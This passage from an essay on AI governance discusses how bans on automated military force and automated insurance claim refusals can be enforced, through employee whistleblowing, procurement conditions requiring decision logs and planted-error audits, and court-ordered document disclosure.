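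Companies also depend on staff who may refuse to help violate a prohibition. After Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on military use, more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their employers to uphold the same limits, according to the campaign. Such employees are also the most likely to report a secret violation, if the law protects them.

Public procurement is a more direct tool. In countries where the state runs most hospitals, a health ministry can refuse to buy triage software unless the software logs who decided each case and the supplier accepts audits with planted errors. The United States government could make such records a condition of paying the insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans. A buyer can withhold payment as soon as an audit is failed, whereas an international body would have to persuade governments to act.

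National courts also have the advantage that they can demand documents. The judge in the UnitedHealth case ordered the company to hand over internal records that few states would show to a foreign inspector. But someone has to suspect a violation before a case can begin. If a police robot killed someone by itself, the death would quickly be reported, and public anger could make much of the inspectors' work unnecessary. A patient whose insurer's software refused her treatment, however, may never learn that no doctor read her file. A ban on automated refusals therefore needs compulsory records and regular audits much more than a ban on automated force does.
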